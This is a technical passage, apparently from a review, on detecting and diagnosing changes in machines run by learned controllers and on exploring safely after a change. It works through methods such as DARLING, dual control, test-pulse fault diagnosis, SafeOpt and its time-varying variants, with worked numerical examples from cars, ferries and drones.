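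*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) uses forced probing to detect changes. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm most of the time, but at regular intervals it inserts an episode in which every action is chosen uniformly at random. Only the detector uses the data from these episodes. For each combination of state, action and time step, the detector keeps a history of rewards and a history of next states, and tests every history for a change in its average. If any test raises an alarm, DARLING restarts the learner from scratch and clears all the histories.

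Probing can take a long time. Suppose one episode in 20 is a probe, random actions reach a particular state at a particular step in 10% of probes, and there are four possible actions. A given combination of state, step and action then comes up once in 800 episodes on average, so ten samples of it take about 8,000 episodes.

The guarantee concerns dynamic regret, the total reward that the learner loses compared with the best policy for each episode. For problems with *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps per episode, *N* changes and *T* episodes, the regret grows no faster than

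$$\sqrt{S\,A\,H^{3}\,N\,T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The guarantee requires that random actions reach every state with some minimum probability, and that changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect data between them. Their experiments violated these conditions in almost all cases, yet DARLING still earned more reward than every competing method on ten simulated benchmarks. MASTER, the earlier method with the strongest theoretical claims, would have needed more than 10¹⁹ episodes before its detector could raise an alarm at all.

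An algorithm can have low regret and still be unsafe. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so even a crash can lose no more than one episode's reward, and the next episode starts as usual. Random actions are harmless in a grid world, but a car that steered at random once every 20 trips would be very dangerous. On physical equipment, probes for changes need to stay within known safe limits, such as a brake test on an empty road. These probes may still miss changes that only appear outside those limits.

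### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm means that the data no longer look normal, which may or may not be dangerous. In Agia's simulated box-closing task, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three detectors that compared camera images with those from earlier successful runs raised an alarm in every one of these successes. The consistency check raised no alarm in 93% of them and still caught 99% of the failures.

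A consistency check may also miss failures when the policy fails consistently, for instance by confidently placing an object in the wrong spot. In tests with mostly this kind of failure, the check caught only 44% of failures. No monitor of ordinary operation can detect a fault that has not yet affected anything, such as the weakened actuator in Nguyen and Huynh's example.

An alarm also does not identify the cause. A heavier load and a weaker motor both make a robot arm accelerate less than predicted, so they can produce similar residuals. In the lunar lander tests, the best detector for a stuck engine control (AUROC 0.919) looked only for unusual states. The fault pushed the lander into unusual positions, and the detector responded to those, so Mittag and colleagues caution against reading the result as a diagnosis of the control.

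The right response to an alert depends on its cause. A car that has lost grip should slow down gently, while one with a faulty speed sensor should first stop relying on that sensor. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend that, before deployment, developers prepare an update strategy that sets out, for each alert, the immediate action, how to assess the impact and how to fix the problem. A system that has left its operational design domain may need different measures from one that has met a poorly learned situation within it, even if the anomaly scores are equal.

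### The cost of false alarms

If each car had one false alarm every 14 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars in constant use would have about 70 an hour. If every false alarm made a car brake hard, it would needlessly endanger the traffic behind the car. False alarms that trigger relearning can do more lasting damage. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva warn that overreacting may discard useful knowledge and disrupt coordination between agents. In DARLING, a false alarm erases both the policy and the record of normal conditions, so for a while the detector has little to compare new data with.

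The delay formula shows how to balance these costs. Let *K* be the number of violations that one false alarm causes, *v* the number per step while a change goes undetected, and *C* the average number of steps between changes. The expected violations per step from false alarms and detection delays together are

$$\frac{K}{M}+\frac{v\,\ln M}{C\,D},\qquad\text{which is smallest when}\qquad M=\frac{K\,C\,D}{v}$$

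Suppose conditions change once every eight hours, the monitor takes 20 readings a second, and the shift is one standard deviation. An undetected change causes violations at 20% of steps. If each false alarm starts a round of relearning that causes 12 violations, as in the earlier example of a relearning robot, the monitor's best setting produces one false alarm every ten days. If an alarm only makes the robot slow down, which counts as 0.1 violations, the best setting produces one every two hours. The detection delays are about 1.7 and 1.2 seconds, so allowing 120 times as many false alarms shortens the delay by only half a second.

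That trade-off depends on knowing the distributions. When the lander's movements are altered, a threshold low enough for PEDM to flag 95% of the steps after the change would also flag 17% of normal steps, or 85 in a 500-step flight. The average false alarm rate across all nine anomalies was 38%. Adding up evidence over time could reduce these false alarms, but only if normal scores are stable enough to tell which scores are unusual.

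A monitor can also use two thresholds. In the Gaussian example, a lower threshold that gives a false alarm every 83 minutes would detect the shift in about 1.2 seconds and could make the robot slow down. A higher threshold, with a false alarm every 58 days, would detect the shift in 1.8 seconds and could trigger relearning. The calculation assumes that evidence keeps arriving at the same rate after the first alarm. If slowing down makes the residuals smaller, as gentle braking does for a car on ice, the score may never reach the higher threshold.

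## Working out what has changed

After an alarm, a controller has to infer the new context from recent states, actions and outcomes, by comparing what happened with what each possible change would have produced.

### One symptom, several causes

Suppose a car with 2.7 metres between its axles takes a left-hand bend at 20 metres per second. The bend has a radius of 100 metres, but the car's lane camera shows it following a wider curve with a radius of 136 metres. The software calculates a front-wheel angle from the curvature of the road, and a motor turns the wheels until a sensor reads that angle. At least three causes could produce this path. The coefficient of friction may have fallen to 0.3, so the tyres cannot supply enough sideways force for a tighter curve. A damaged linkage may be turning the wheels through only 74% of the intended angle. Or the sensor may read 0.4 degrees too far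 to the left, so the motor stops too early.

On a slippery road the car has to slow down, and turning the wheels further achieves nothing because the tyres are already at their limit. If the linkage is damaged, the software can command 1.36 times the usual angle until someone repairs it. If the sensor is biased, the software should subtract 0.4 degrees from each reading.

Correcting for the wrong fault can be worse than not correcting at all. If the software mistakes the biased sensor for a damaged linkage and multiplies its commands by 1.36, the car will follow a radius of about 62 metres in the next right-hand bend, where the intended radius is 100 metres. Without any correction, it would follow a radius of 79 metres. The tighter curve requires nearly all the grip available on dry asphalt.

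Bayes' rule gives the standard way to weigh the causes. For each possible cause *h*, the controller multiplies its prior probability by the probability of every observed change of state:

$$p(h\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;p(h)\prod_{t}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,h)$$

Say that slippery roads account for 90% of such cases, damaged linkages for 8% and biased sensors for 2%. The wide curve at 20 metres per second is equally likely under all three, so it leaves these numbers as they are. Other manoeuvres would separate them:

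| Cause | Same bend at 10 m/s | Straight road | Right-hand bend at 20 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low friction | Stays in lane | Goes straight | Runs wide |
| Damaged linkage | Runs wide | Goes straight | Runs wide |
| Biased angle sensor | Runs wide | Drifts right | Cuts inside |

The car might slow to 10 metres per second and still run wide. If that is ten times more likely with either fault than on a slippery road, the probabilities become 47%, 42% and 11%. Slowing down was both informative and the safest thing to do, but the safest action is not always informative.

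Hodge and colleagues list faults in the machine and changes in its surroundings as separate causes of shifted data. The distinction also matters after the diagnosis, because a fault stays with a car on any road, while ice affects the car only until it reaches a dry stretch.

### Learning to infer the context

Engineers can list three causes for a car running wide, but they can't list every combination of mass, friction, drag and brake wear. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, train a neural network, called an encoder, to infer the context, using a simulator with many random settings of the physical parameters. The encoder takes in one transition at a time (the state, action, next state, reward and cost) and produces a Gaussian estimate of *z*, a short list of numbers that represents the context. Multiplying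 the Gaussians from many transitions gives a single estimate. If one transition gives *z* with a typical error of 1, a hundred equally informative and independent transitions give it with an error of 0.1.

Training shapes the numbers in *z* to help predict future rewards and costs, and a penalty discourages the encoder from keeping any other information. The numbers have no preset meaning, so a mechanic could not tell from them which part had worn out.

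The policy receives *z* along with the state, so it can brake differently on ice and on asphalt. Han and Feng prove that a policy without this input has a loss that no amount of data can remove. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state, and the wrong action adds a loss of δ. A policy that picks the first environment's correct action with probability *p* has an average loss of (1 − *p*)δ in that environment and *p*δ in the second, so its average loss is at least δ/2 in one of them.

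But a policy that relies on *z* will choose actions for the wrong environment if *z* is wrong, and *z* is least accurate at the start. Han and Feng therefore make the policy more cautious when it has little data. A second network predicts the whole distribution of future cost, and a risk level η sets which part of the distribution counts. At η = 0 the method looks at the average over all outcomes, and at η = 0.9 only at the worst tenth. It then adjusts the policy's action to bring the predicted cost under the limit, stopping after a fixed number of attempts. The caution is sufficient if

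$$\Delta_c(\eta)\;\ge\;L_c\,\epsilon(N)$$

where ε(*N*) is the expected error in *z* after *N* transitions, *L* is the most that expected cost can change per unit of error, and Δ is the cost that the extra caution saves. With an error of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 4, caution has to save at least 2 units of cost. As data accumulate the error shrinks, and η can fall.

Han and Feng tested the method on a simulated robot that navigates around hazards and on a simulated car in a line of traffic, where the cost rises as a rear-end collision gets closer. They compared it with, among others, a policy trained in a single setting, a policy trained on random settings without an encoder, and SPiDR, which builds a pessimistic safety margin into training. All the policies met the cost limit or came close to it in training. In new environments the results differed widely:

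| Policy | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Navigation reward | Driving cost (limit 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder with adjustable caution | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 |
| Encoder only | 10.1 | 54.2 | not tested |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 |
| Random settings, no encoder | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 |
| Single setting | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 |

The encoder accounted for most of the reduction in navigation cost. The adjustable caution helped early on, because without it the cost started above the limit and fell only as the estimate of *z* improved. Both safer policies lost close to half of the reward.

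The new environments were also simulations, some of them harsher than anything in training. In the driving task, the brakes had 20% to 50% of their default force, compared with 50% to 100% in training. The harsher conditions make the result more impressive, but the theory does not cover them, because it assumes that the real conditions lie within the training range. More awkwardly, the theory may not cover the start of the adjustment period, because it guarantees that a safe risk level exists only after some minimum number of transitions. In practice, Han and Feng also calibrated the risk level to the median simulated environment, which leaves about half of the environments with a larger error than the method allows for.

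The method also assumes that conditions stay fixed while the machine is running. The encoder does not use the order of the transitions, so data from dry asphalt would distort its estimate on ice, much as old readings distorted the average friction in the earlier example. Han and Feng suggest adding a change detector for this case, which could signal when to discard old data.

### Steering and testing at the same time

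So far the data have come from whatever the controller happened to do. In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that an action on an uncertain system both moves the system and reveals how it responds. He called the problem of choosing actions with both effects in mind dual control.

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the conflict with a system that has one unknown number. Take a ferry that is *x* metres off its line. A rudder command *u* moves it sideways by *bu* metres, and waves add a random push with variance *Q*. The controller believes that *b* has mean μ and standard deviation σ. If rudder effort costs nothing, two simple rules are

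$$u=-\frac{x}{\mu}\qquad\text{and}\qquad u=-\frac{\mu x}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

The first rule, certainty equivalence, treats the best estimate as the truth. The second, cautious control, minimises the expected squared error after the next step. Whichever rule the ferry uses, its uncertainty afterwards is

$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2=\frac{\sigma^2 Q}{u^2\sigma^2+Q}$$

so larger commands teach it more.

Suppose the ferry is 2 metres off its line, μ is 0.5, σ is 2 and *Q* is 1. The ferry has just unloaded its cargo, and *b* is really 2. Certainty equivalence gives a command of −4, which moves the ferry 8 metres and leaves it 6 metres off on the other side, but σ drops to 0.25. Cautious control gives a command of −0.24, which moves the ferry half a metre in the right direction, and σ drops only to 1.8. With still greater uncertainty, the cautious command shrinks towards zero, so the controller neither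 acts nor learns. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

Cautious control is best if only one step remains, because there is no later step in which to use the information gained. With two or more steps, the information from a larger first command can improve later control enough to outweigh the extra error in the first step. The ideal balance between caution and learning is practically impossible to compute for most systems, and even the two-step version of this small problem has no closed-form solution.

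Deliberate testing is not always worthwhile. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated seven versions of a similar two-step problem. In one version the estimate of *b* was exactly zero, so every method without deliberate probing applied no input and gained no information. Their average cost was 24.1, compared with 18.7 for a probing method and 17.6 for the best possible first input. In the other six versions the probing method did about 0.6% to 8% worse than cautious control. Ordinary control inputs already revealed enough about *b*, and a two-step problem leaves little time to benefit from knowing more. Probing also gains nothing when the controller's actions cannot affect its uncertainty, just as braking harder does not improve a car's estimate of the air temperature. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian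 Active Inference* (2026) traces this condition through the later work on Feldbaum's idea.

Where actions affect fault detection, the choice of action can greatly change how long detection takes. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) simulated one fault under 196 different constant inputs. Some inputs revealed the fault in one step, while others took at least 42.

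### Faults that ordinary operation cannot reveal

The extreme case is a worn actuator that the current policy does not use. Suppose an actuator delivers a fraction *g* of each command. If the policy always commands zero, the actuator delivers zero whether *g* is 1 or 0.2. Nguyen and Huynh prove that every measurement then has the same distribution before and after the fault. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions is zero, which makes the delay in Lorden's formula infinite. A better sensor or a lower alarm threshold would not help detect the fault.

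Their method uses test pulses to find such faults before a new task needs the actuator. Each pulse is a short movement, eight time steps long in the main experiments, that exercises one actuator. A model predicts the response of a healthy machine and that of a machine whose actuator has 35% of its strength. Let **h** be the difference between the two predictions and **r** the difference between the measured response and the healthy prediction. The score is

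$$S=\frac{\mathbf r\cdot\mathbf h}{\lVert\mathbf h\rVert}$$

which is large if the machine deviates in the direction that the fault would cause. For example, if **h** is (−3, −4) and **r** is (−2, −4), then *S* is 22/5 = 4.4. Dividing by the length of **h** again gives 0.88, so the deviation is 88% as large as the model predicts for the fault. A loss of 65% would give 100%, so the actuator has lost about 57% of its strength.

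The method sorts the score *S* into one of five bins. Calibration runs show how often each bin occurs for a fault in each location, and the method uses these frequencies in Bayes' rule to update its belief about which actuator, if any, is faulty. It then chooses the pulse that should reduce the risk to future tasks the most for its cost. The exact value of *S* affects only the estimate of severity, and only if its bin is more likely with the fault than without it. The severity estimate never affects the belief about location, so Nguyen and Huynh can prove that errors in the estimate do not change which pulses the method runs or when it raises an alarm.

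After an alarm, the method may run up to two more test movements to refine its estimates. It then multiplies actuator commands by E[*g*]/E[*g*²], the cautious rule from the ferry example. If *g* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6, the factor is 2.0, rather than the 2.2 that would compensate for the average *g*.

Finally, the method decides for each possible task whether to use the corrected policy. It predicts the policy's return, a score of up to 1 for how accurately the machine follows a set movement, and subtracts three standard deviations. If the model is right, this should give a lower bound that holds at least 90% of the time. The method uses the policy only if the bound is at least 0.85. A prediction of 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.02 passes, since the bound is 0.88. With a standard deviation of 0.04, the bound is 0.82, so the method abstains and hands over to a fallback policy.

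Nguyen and Huynh compared the method with seven others on simulated robots, giving each the same pulses and the same budget. In most runs one unused actuator lost 65% of its strength, and the next task arrived 15 to 35 rounds later. Averaged over four robots, the method detected 75.6% of the faults, compared with 59.5% for the best competitor, and its average delay was 14.9 rounds instead of 17.0. Results for individual robots varied much more:

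| Robot | Faults detected | Best competitor | Return | Best competitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 55.5% | 32.5% | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Half-Cheetah | 75.0% | 33.5% | 0.987 | 0.969 |
| Hopper | 98.5% | 98.5% | 0.994 | 0.892 |
| Humanoid | 16.5% | 24.0% | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Swimmer | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Walker2d | 73.5% | 77.0% | 0.991 | 0.960 |

The humanoid has 16 actuators that could be faulty, but there was time for only about three to seven pulses between the fault and the next task, so no method could test them all. In a separate experiment on four robots, the detection rate rose from 20% with two opportunities for a pulse to 69% with six.

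The actual return fell below the certified bound in 15.4% of cases, against a target of 10%. The best competitor, using the same kind of certificate, had a rate of 16.7%, but the difference was not much larger than the variation between runs. The conditions were also favourable, because the faults had exactly the severity used for calibration. When two simulated walking robots had faults of other severities, the violation rate was 26.7%, even though the method abstained 64% of the time.

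Across eleven small simulated plants, the method ranked first when the actuator retained 35% or less of its strength, but was only average for milder faults, whose effects are hard to distinguish from noise. It ranked fifth of eight on a battery pack, where the response to a pulse is not proportional to the loss of strength. In an inventory problem with unreliable suppliers, it wrongly declared the system ready in 4% to 8% of cases, compared with 0% to 1% for the best competitor.

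Even when a change is diagnosed correctly, it may be impossible to make the correction it requires. In a simulated power grid, compensating for a badly weakened generator sometimes required its output to change faster than the generator could manage. The certificate does not account for such limits.

### Keeping the machine safe during a test

Each pulse in these experiments began from a saved simulator state, so a fall during one pulse did not carry over to the next, and nothing had to protect the machine. Nguyen and Huynh give no formal safety guarantee and leave tests under explicit safety constraints to future work. In their driving simulation, the pulses pushed one way and then equally far the other way, which limits the disturbance, but a fault that weakens only one direction would make the two pushes unequal.

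A safer rule is to run a test only if the machine could recover from every outcome that its current estimates allow. The ferry's estimate of *b* ranges from roughly −3.5 to 4.5, two standard deviations either side of the mean. If the ferry has 9 metres of clear water on each side, and the waves are ignored, a command of 2 keeps it within that space for any *b* in that range. The command would reduce σ from 2 to about 0.5, which is most of the reduction that the reckless command of −4 would bring.

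Spacecraft planners apply a similar rule to whole trajectories. *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) accepts a trajectory only if, from every point on it, the craft could still escape to a safe higher or lower orbit after certain thruster failures. The craft then has an escape route before anyone knows which thruster has failed, but only for failures that the designers specified.

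### When the true cause is not on the list

The probabilities in Bayes' rule always add up to 1, so some cause on the list will look likely even if none is right. Suppose the data have a one-in-a-million chance under one cause and a one-in-a-billion chance under the only other. If both causes were equally likely beforehand, the controller assigns the first a probability of 99.9%, even though it fits the data badly. Nguyen and Huynh's method assumes that at most one actuator is faulty, so two simultaneous faults could lead to this kind of error. Function encoders, which model new dynamics as a weighted sum of learned functions, replace the list with a continuous range, but a change can fall outside that range too.

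Hodge and colleagues use the term "closed-world assumption" for the common practice of treating training and operating data as if they came from the same distribution. Diagnosing a change from a fixed list of causes relies on a similar assumption, that the true cause is on the list. The consequences can be severe on public roads. In 2023, a Cruise driverless car in San Francisco wrongly classified a collision with a pedestrian as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her along.

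Changing the diagnosis frequently can also do harm. Some control systems keep a separate controller for each possible cause and switch to whichever currently fits best. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that switching can make a system unstable even if it would be stable under each controller alone. A supervisor that switches at every small shift in the probabilities of the causes may therefore destabilize the system itself.

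One safeguard is to check whether the chosen explanation fits the data well in absolute terms. If the explanation is right, the residuals of the corrected model should look like ordinary noise again, and a CUSUM monitor can test whether they do. If they don't, the controller should treat the cause as unknown and stay cautious.

The check can still fail if a cause missing from the list has the same effects as one on it. A steady crosswind from the left makes a car run wide in left-hand bends, drift right on straight roads and cut inside in right-hand bends, just as the biased angle sensor does. Subtracting 0.4 degrees from each sensor reading could make the residuals look normal for as long as the wind blows. When the car enters a tunnel at 20 metres per second, the tunnel blocks the wind but the correction remains, which would move the car about two metres to the left within two seconds.

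## Exploring without leaving the safe set

The ferry in the earlier example could test its rudder safely because it had room for the largest push its estimates allowed. A controller without such estimates can still explore safely if it starts from an action known to be safe and tries new ones only when its measurements rule out a bad result. Most safety guarantees for this approach assume that conditions stay the same, so a change can invalidate the whole safe set at once.

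### Growing the safe set

SafeOpt, an algorithm Sui and colleagues published in 2015, works this way. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended it to several safety conditions at once and used it to tune a quadrotor drone's controller.

Suppose a drone hovers near a wall, and its operator wants it to stay at least half a metre away. Its controller has one adjustable setting, the gain, which determines how strongly it corrects position errors. A higher gain usually keeps the drone closer to its target but can make it overshoot towards the wall. Let the spare clearance *g*(*a*) be the drone's smallest distance from the wall during a test flight at gain *a*, minus half a metre. The gain is safe if *g*(*a*) is at least zero.

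Nobody knows *g* in advance, so SafeOpt needs at least one gain that an engineer or a simulator has already shown to be safe. After each flight, it fits a Gaussian process to the measurements. This statistical model gives an estimate μ of the clearance at every gain, along with a standard deviation σ that is small near tested gains and larger further away. SafeOpt takes the lower confidence bound as the worst case:

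$$\ell(a)=\mu(a)-\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(a)$$

where β sets how cautious the bound is. The designer also supplies a smoothness limit *L*, the most that the clearance can change per unit of gain. A new gain *a*′ joins the safe set if some gain *a* already in the set satisfies

$$\ell(a)-L\,|a-a'|\ge 0$$

Suppose a gain of 1.0 is known to be safe, *L* is 2 and √β is 2. A flight at 1.0 gives an estimate of 0.9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the worst case is 0.7. The inequality then certifies every gain within 0.7/2 = 0.35, from 0.65 to 1.35. The drone can now fly at 1.35 and repeat the calculation:

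| Gain tested | Estimated clearance | Worst case | Highest gain certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.9 m | 0.7 m | 1.35 |
| 1.35 | 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 1.55 |
| 1.55 | 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 1.60 |

The steps get smaller as the clearance shrinks. Among the gains that might perform best and those whose results might enlarge the safe set, SafeOpt tests the one with the most uncertain result, so it doesn't always test at the edge. It may never find the best gain overall. If gains around 2.0 were unsafe, for example, the safe set could not expand past them to include gains from 2.5 to 3.0, even if those were safe.

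Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, every setting tested during the run is safe. The proof requires a known limit on how complicated *g* can be, and the certificate can be wrong if *L* is too small. If the clearance could really change by 4 metres per unit of gain, a flight at 1.35 might have a clearance of −0.7 metres, which means hitting the wall. Setting *L* to 7 would be much safer, but the first flight would then certify gains only up to 1.1.

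### What a change does to the certificate

Once SafeOpt certifies a gain as safe, it never withdraws the certificate. It keeps only the part of each new confidence interval that overlaps with the earlier ones, so its worst-case estimate for a gain never gets worse. This is reasonable if *g* is fixed, but if a heavier battery reduces the clearance at gain 1.55 from 0.3 metres to −0.1, SafeOpt still counts that gain as safe.

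If the controller can measure what changed, the model can include it as an input. Berkenkamp and colleagues added context variables to the Gaussian process, so that data from a flight with a 100-gram load improves predictions a lot for a 110-gram load but only a little for a 300-gram one. They used this method to adapt a drone's controller to different flying speeds.

For hidden changes, the safety margin has to shrink as measurements age. If the clearance at any gain can change by at most *r* metres per day, a measurement that is *n* days old certifies *a*′ only if

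$$\ell(a)-L\,|a-a'|-r\,n\ge 0$$

Suppose wear can take away 0.05 metres of clearance per day, and the drone made all three test flights on the same day and then went into storage. The result at gain 1.55, with a worst-case clearance of 0.1 metres, expires after 2 days, the result at 1.35 after 8 days, and the result at 1.0 after 14 days. From day 15, the safe set is empty, and even the gain the engineer started with has no certificate. The engineer would need a new flight to certify any gain again, but no flight is certified as safe.

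The drone therefore has to fly at a safe gain before day 14 to keep its safe set. Another flight at 1.0 with the same result would give it 14 more days. The most aggressive gains expire first because they have the least clearance to spare, so the controller has to test them often to keep using them.

A sudden change can remove the whole margin. If a new payload could reduce the clearance by up to 0.8 metres, the worst-case clearance of 0.7 metres at gain 1.0 is no longer enough, however recent the measurement.

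### Building time into the model

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) presents TVSafeOpt, an algorithm whose Gaussian process treats time as another input, so that measurements count for less as they get older. In one of the paper's examples, the assumed correlation between the safety function's values at two moments is 0.61 when they are 15 steps apart, 0.14 at 30 steps and 0.01 at 45.

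TVSafeOpt also widens its old confidence intervals at every step by *L*(*t*), the most that any safety function can change during step *t*. It certifies a setting only if the worst case leaves a further margin of *L*(*t*). The safe set can therefore shrink. If it becomes empty, the algorithm stops and the machine needs another way to stay safe.

Li and colleagues prove that every setting in the safe set is safe with high probability, without using a change detector. The designer has to know *L*(*t*) in advance, which is much easier for wear than for sudden faults. If a tyre might burst at any moment, *L*(*t*) would have to be as large as the effect of a burst at every step, and usually no setting could then be certified as safe.

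In a simulated test, the safe region was a disc that moved back and forth every 50 steps. SafeOpt and TVSafeOpt both started from a single safe point. At steps 30 and 170 the disc had moved away from that point, but SafeOpt still counted it and other points outside the disc as safe. TVSafeOpt's safe sets stayed inside the disc at all three steps that Li and colleagues show. Its cumulative regret, the total reward lost compared with the best safe choice at each step, was 77% lower than SafeOpt's.

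The second test simulated a station with three gas compressors, which had to meet changing demand using as little power as possible. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 74% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and cumulative regret was 75% higher. TVSafeOpt's safe sets still contained some unsafe settings, so the model's assumptions probably did not hold exactly.

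Since *L* and *L*(*t*) are hard to estimate in practice, Li and colleagues also offer a version that certifies any setting whose current worst case is at least zero. Safety then depends on the Gaussian process alone. If it models conditions as changing more slowly than they do, its predictions will rely on old measurements for too long.

### Resetting after a mismatch

Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2024), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, make no assumption about the rate of change. Their algorithm, ETSO, explores with SafeOpt for a fixed number of flights and then keeps the best gains it has found. After every flight, it compares the measured performance *J* with the prediction, and it resets if

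$$|J-\mu(a)|>\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma(a)+w$$

where *w* allows for measurement noise and ρ sets how large a mismatch to tolerate. At a reset, the drone goes back to a simple backup controller. ETSO discards its data except for the latest measurement, and starts exploring again from the backup.

Only the backup and settings very close to it count as safe at that point. The safety argument depends on four assumptions: the backup works in all conditions that can occur, changes are some minimum time apart, ETSO detects every relevant change, and the gains in use when a change happens do not make the drone fail before ETSO detects it.

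The trigger is least sensitive during exploration, when the drone tries gains with uncertain results. For example, if √ρ is 3 and *w* is 0.05, a well-tested gain with a standard deviation of 0.02 triggers a reset at a mismatch of 0.11, while a new gain with a standard deviation of 0.1 triggers one only at 0.35. In all the experiments, the change came after ETSO had stopped exploring, so they do not test how well the trigger detects a change during exploration.

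Holzapfel and colleagues tuned four gains of a small quadcopter flying a figure eight. In one simulated experiment, they multiplied the gains of its attitude controller, which keeps the drone at the right tilt, by 0.65 halfway through. A version of SafeOpt that never stopped exploring crashed in all 50 runs. ETSO never crashed, and neither did a version of SafeOpt that had stopped exploring after 15 flights. The crashes therefore happened because SafeOpt kept exploring with an outdated safe set, since the gains it had already settled on were still safe enough.

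On the real quadcopter, with a larger change, each version of SafeOpt crashed in two of ten runs and ETSO did not crash. This is weak evidence because, with so few runs, there would be about an 18% chance that none of the four crashes happened to ETSO even if all three methods were equally likely to crash. Holzapfel and colleagues also note that one flight could affect the next, even though they left time between flights.

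When the path changed from a figure eight to an hourglass at the same height, performance hardly changed and ETSO kept its gains without resetting. It reset when the new path included climbs and descents, and then found better gains than the version of SafeOpt that had stopped exploring.

### Cautious first runs in a new setting

Some earlier methods tried to make a policy's first runs in a new setting less dangerous without certifying individual actions. Held and colleagues (2017) did not need a safe initial policy for their robot arm because they started it with a low torque limit. Their rule keeps the violation rate times the torque limit within the tolerated damage. Since the violation rate cannot exceed 1, any torque limit below the tolerated damage keeps the first run within that bound, however badly the policy performs.

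In simulation, the tolerated damage was 0.5. The arm's torque limit started at 0.1 newton metres and could rise by at most 5% per round, so reaching the maximum of 3 newton metres took at least 70 rounds, or nearly an hour of movement. Damage still exceeded the tolerated level in some trials with few runs per round, but never when rounds had more runs.

The real arm had so much friction that it had to start at a torque of 1.8 newton metres, with a tolerated damage of 1.3. At that torque, the first run was no longer safe by construction, because a violation rate above 72% would have exceeded the damage limit. All three test runs of the method stayed within the limit.

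Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, compare their approach to a driver in an unfamiliar rental car, who goes slowly and takes wide turns until she knows how it responds. Their method, CARL, first trains in simulators with varied hidden conditions, where crashes do no harm. Several neural networks learn to predict what each action will lead to and which states are catastrophic. In a new setting, CARL simulates many possible action sequences *A* and gives each the score

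$$R_\lambda(A)=R(A)-\lambda\,g(A)$$

where *R* is the average predicted reward, *g* is the predicted probability of catastrophe added up over the sequence, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. CARL carries out the first action of the best sequence, updates its model with the result and plans again.

Suppose cutting a corner has a predicted reward of 100 and a *g* of 0.2, while a wide turn has a reward of 90 and a *g* of 0.02. With λ at 100, the scores are 80 and 88, so the car takes the wide turn. With λ at 50, they are 90 and 89, so it cuts the corner. The penalty makes the policy more cautious but doesn't limit the risk it may accept.

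Zhang and colleagues tested CARL over ten episodes in most of their new settings. In a driving task, it had trained with cars 0.05 to 0.1 wide in the simulator's units. With a car 0.2 wide, it was the only method that turned the corner, while the others hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. CARL drove more slowly, took wider turns, and sometimes backed up to complete one.

The results were much worse for a cart balancing a pole. Training had used pole lengths of 0.4 to 0.8, and at lengths of 1.5 or more, nearly every method failed in every episode. CARL only delayed the failures. Its networks had learned to predict catastrophes from shorter poles, and their predictions for longer ones were too inaccurate for cautious planning to prevent failure.

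The choice of what to be cautious about also matters, because a low reward can be a poor indicator of danger. Another version of CARL did not use the catastrophe predictions and instead scored each sequence by the worst half of its predicted rewards. In a task where a robot hand had to rotate two balls, this version dropped them more often than a method with no added caution.

### From a few gains to whole policies

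SafeOpt works for a handful of settings, but a neural network policy may have hundreds of thousands. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) therefore learns a model of the dynamics instead of a direct map from settings to safety. It treats a policy as safe if its expected cost stays within the limit under every model consistent with the data. It first picks the safe policies that visit the states and actions where its predictions are most uncertain. The new data rule out some of the models, which lets more policies into the safe set. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward.

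As and colleagues prove that ActSafe keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with high probability, if learning starts from a set of safe policies. They call it unrealistic to expect safety without any prior knowledge. In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration, while a version that ignored model uncertainty did incur cost.

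For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the initial safe policies with 200,000 practice steps in which violations did not count. These steps were 4% of the training, but at ten steps a second they would mean more than five hours of unprotected operation on a real machine. Afterwards, ActSafe caused far fewer violations than competing methods, but its practical version relies on a hand-tuned uncertainty penalty and has no formal guarantee.

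ActSafe may also perform poorly while it explores, because it ignores the task during that phase. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, address this with SOOPER, which pursues reward and information at the same time. It starts from a cautious policy, called the prior policy, that engineers can train in a simulator or from recorded data. At each step, SOOPER may use its new policy only if

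$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

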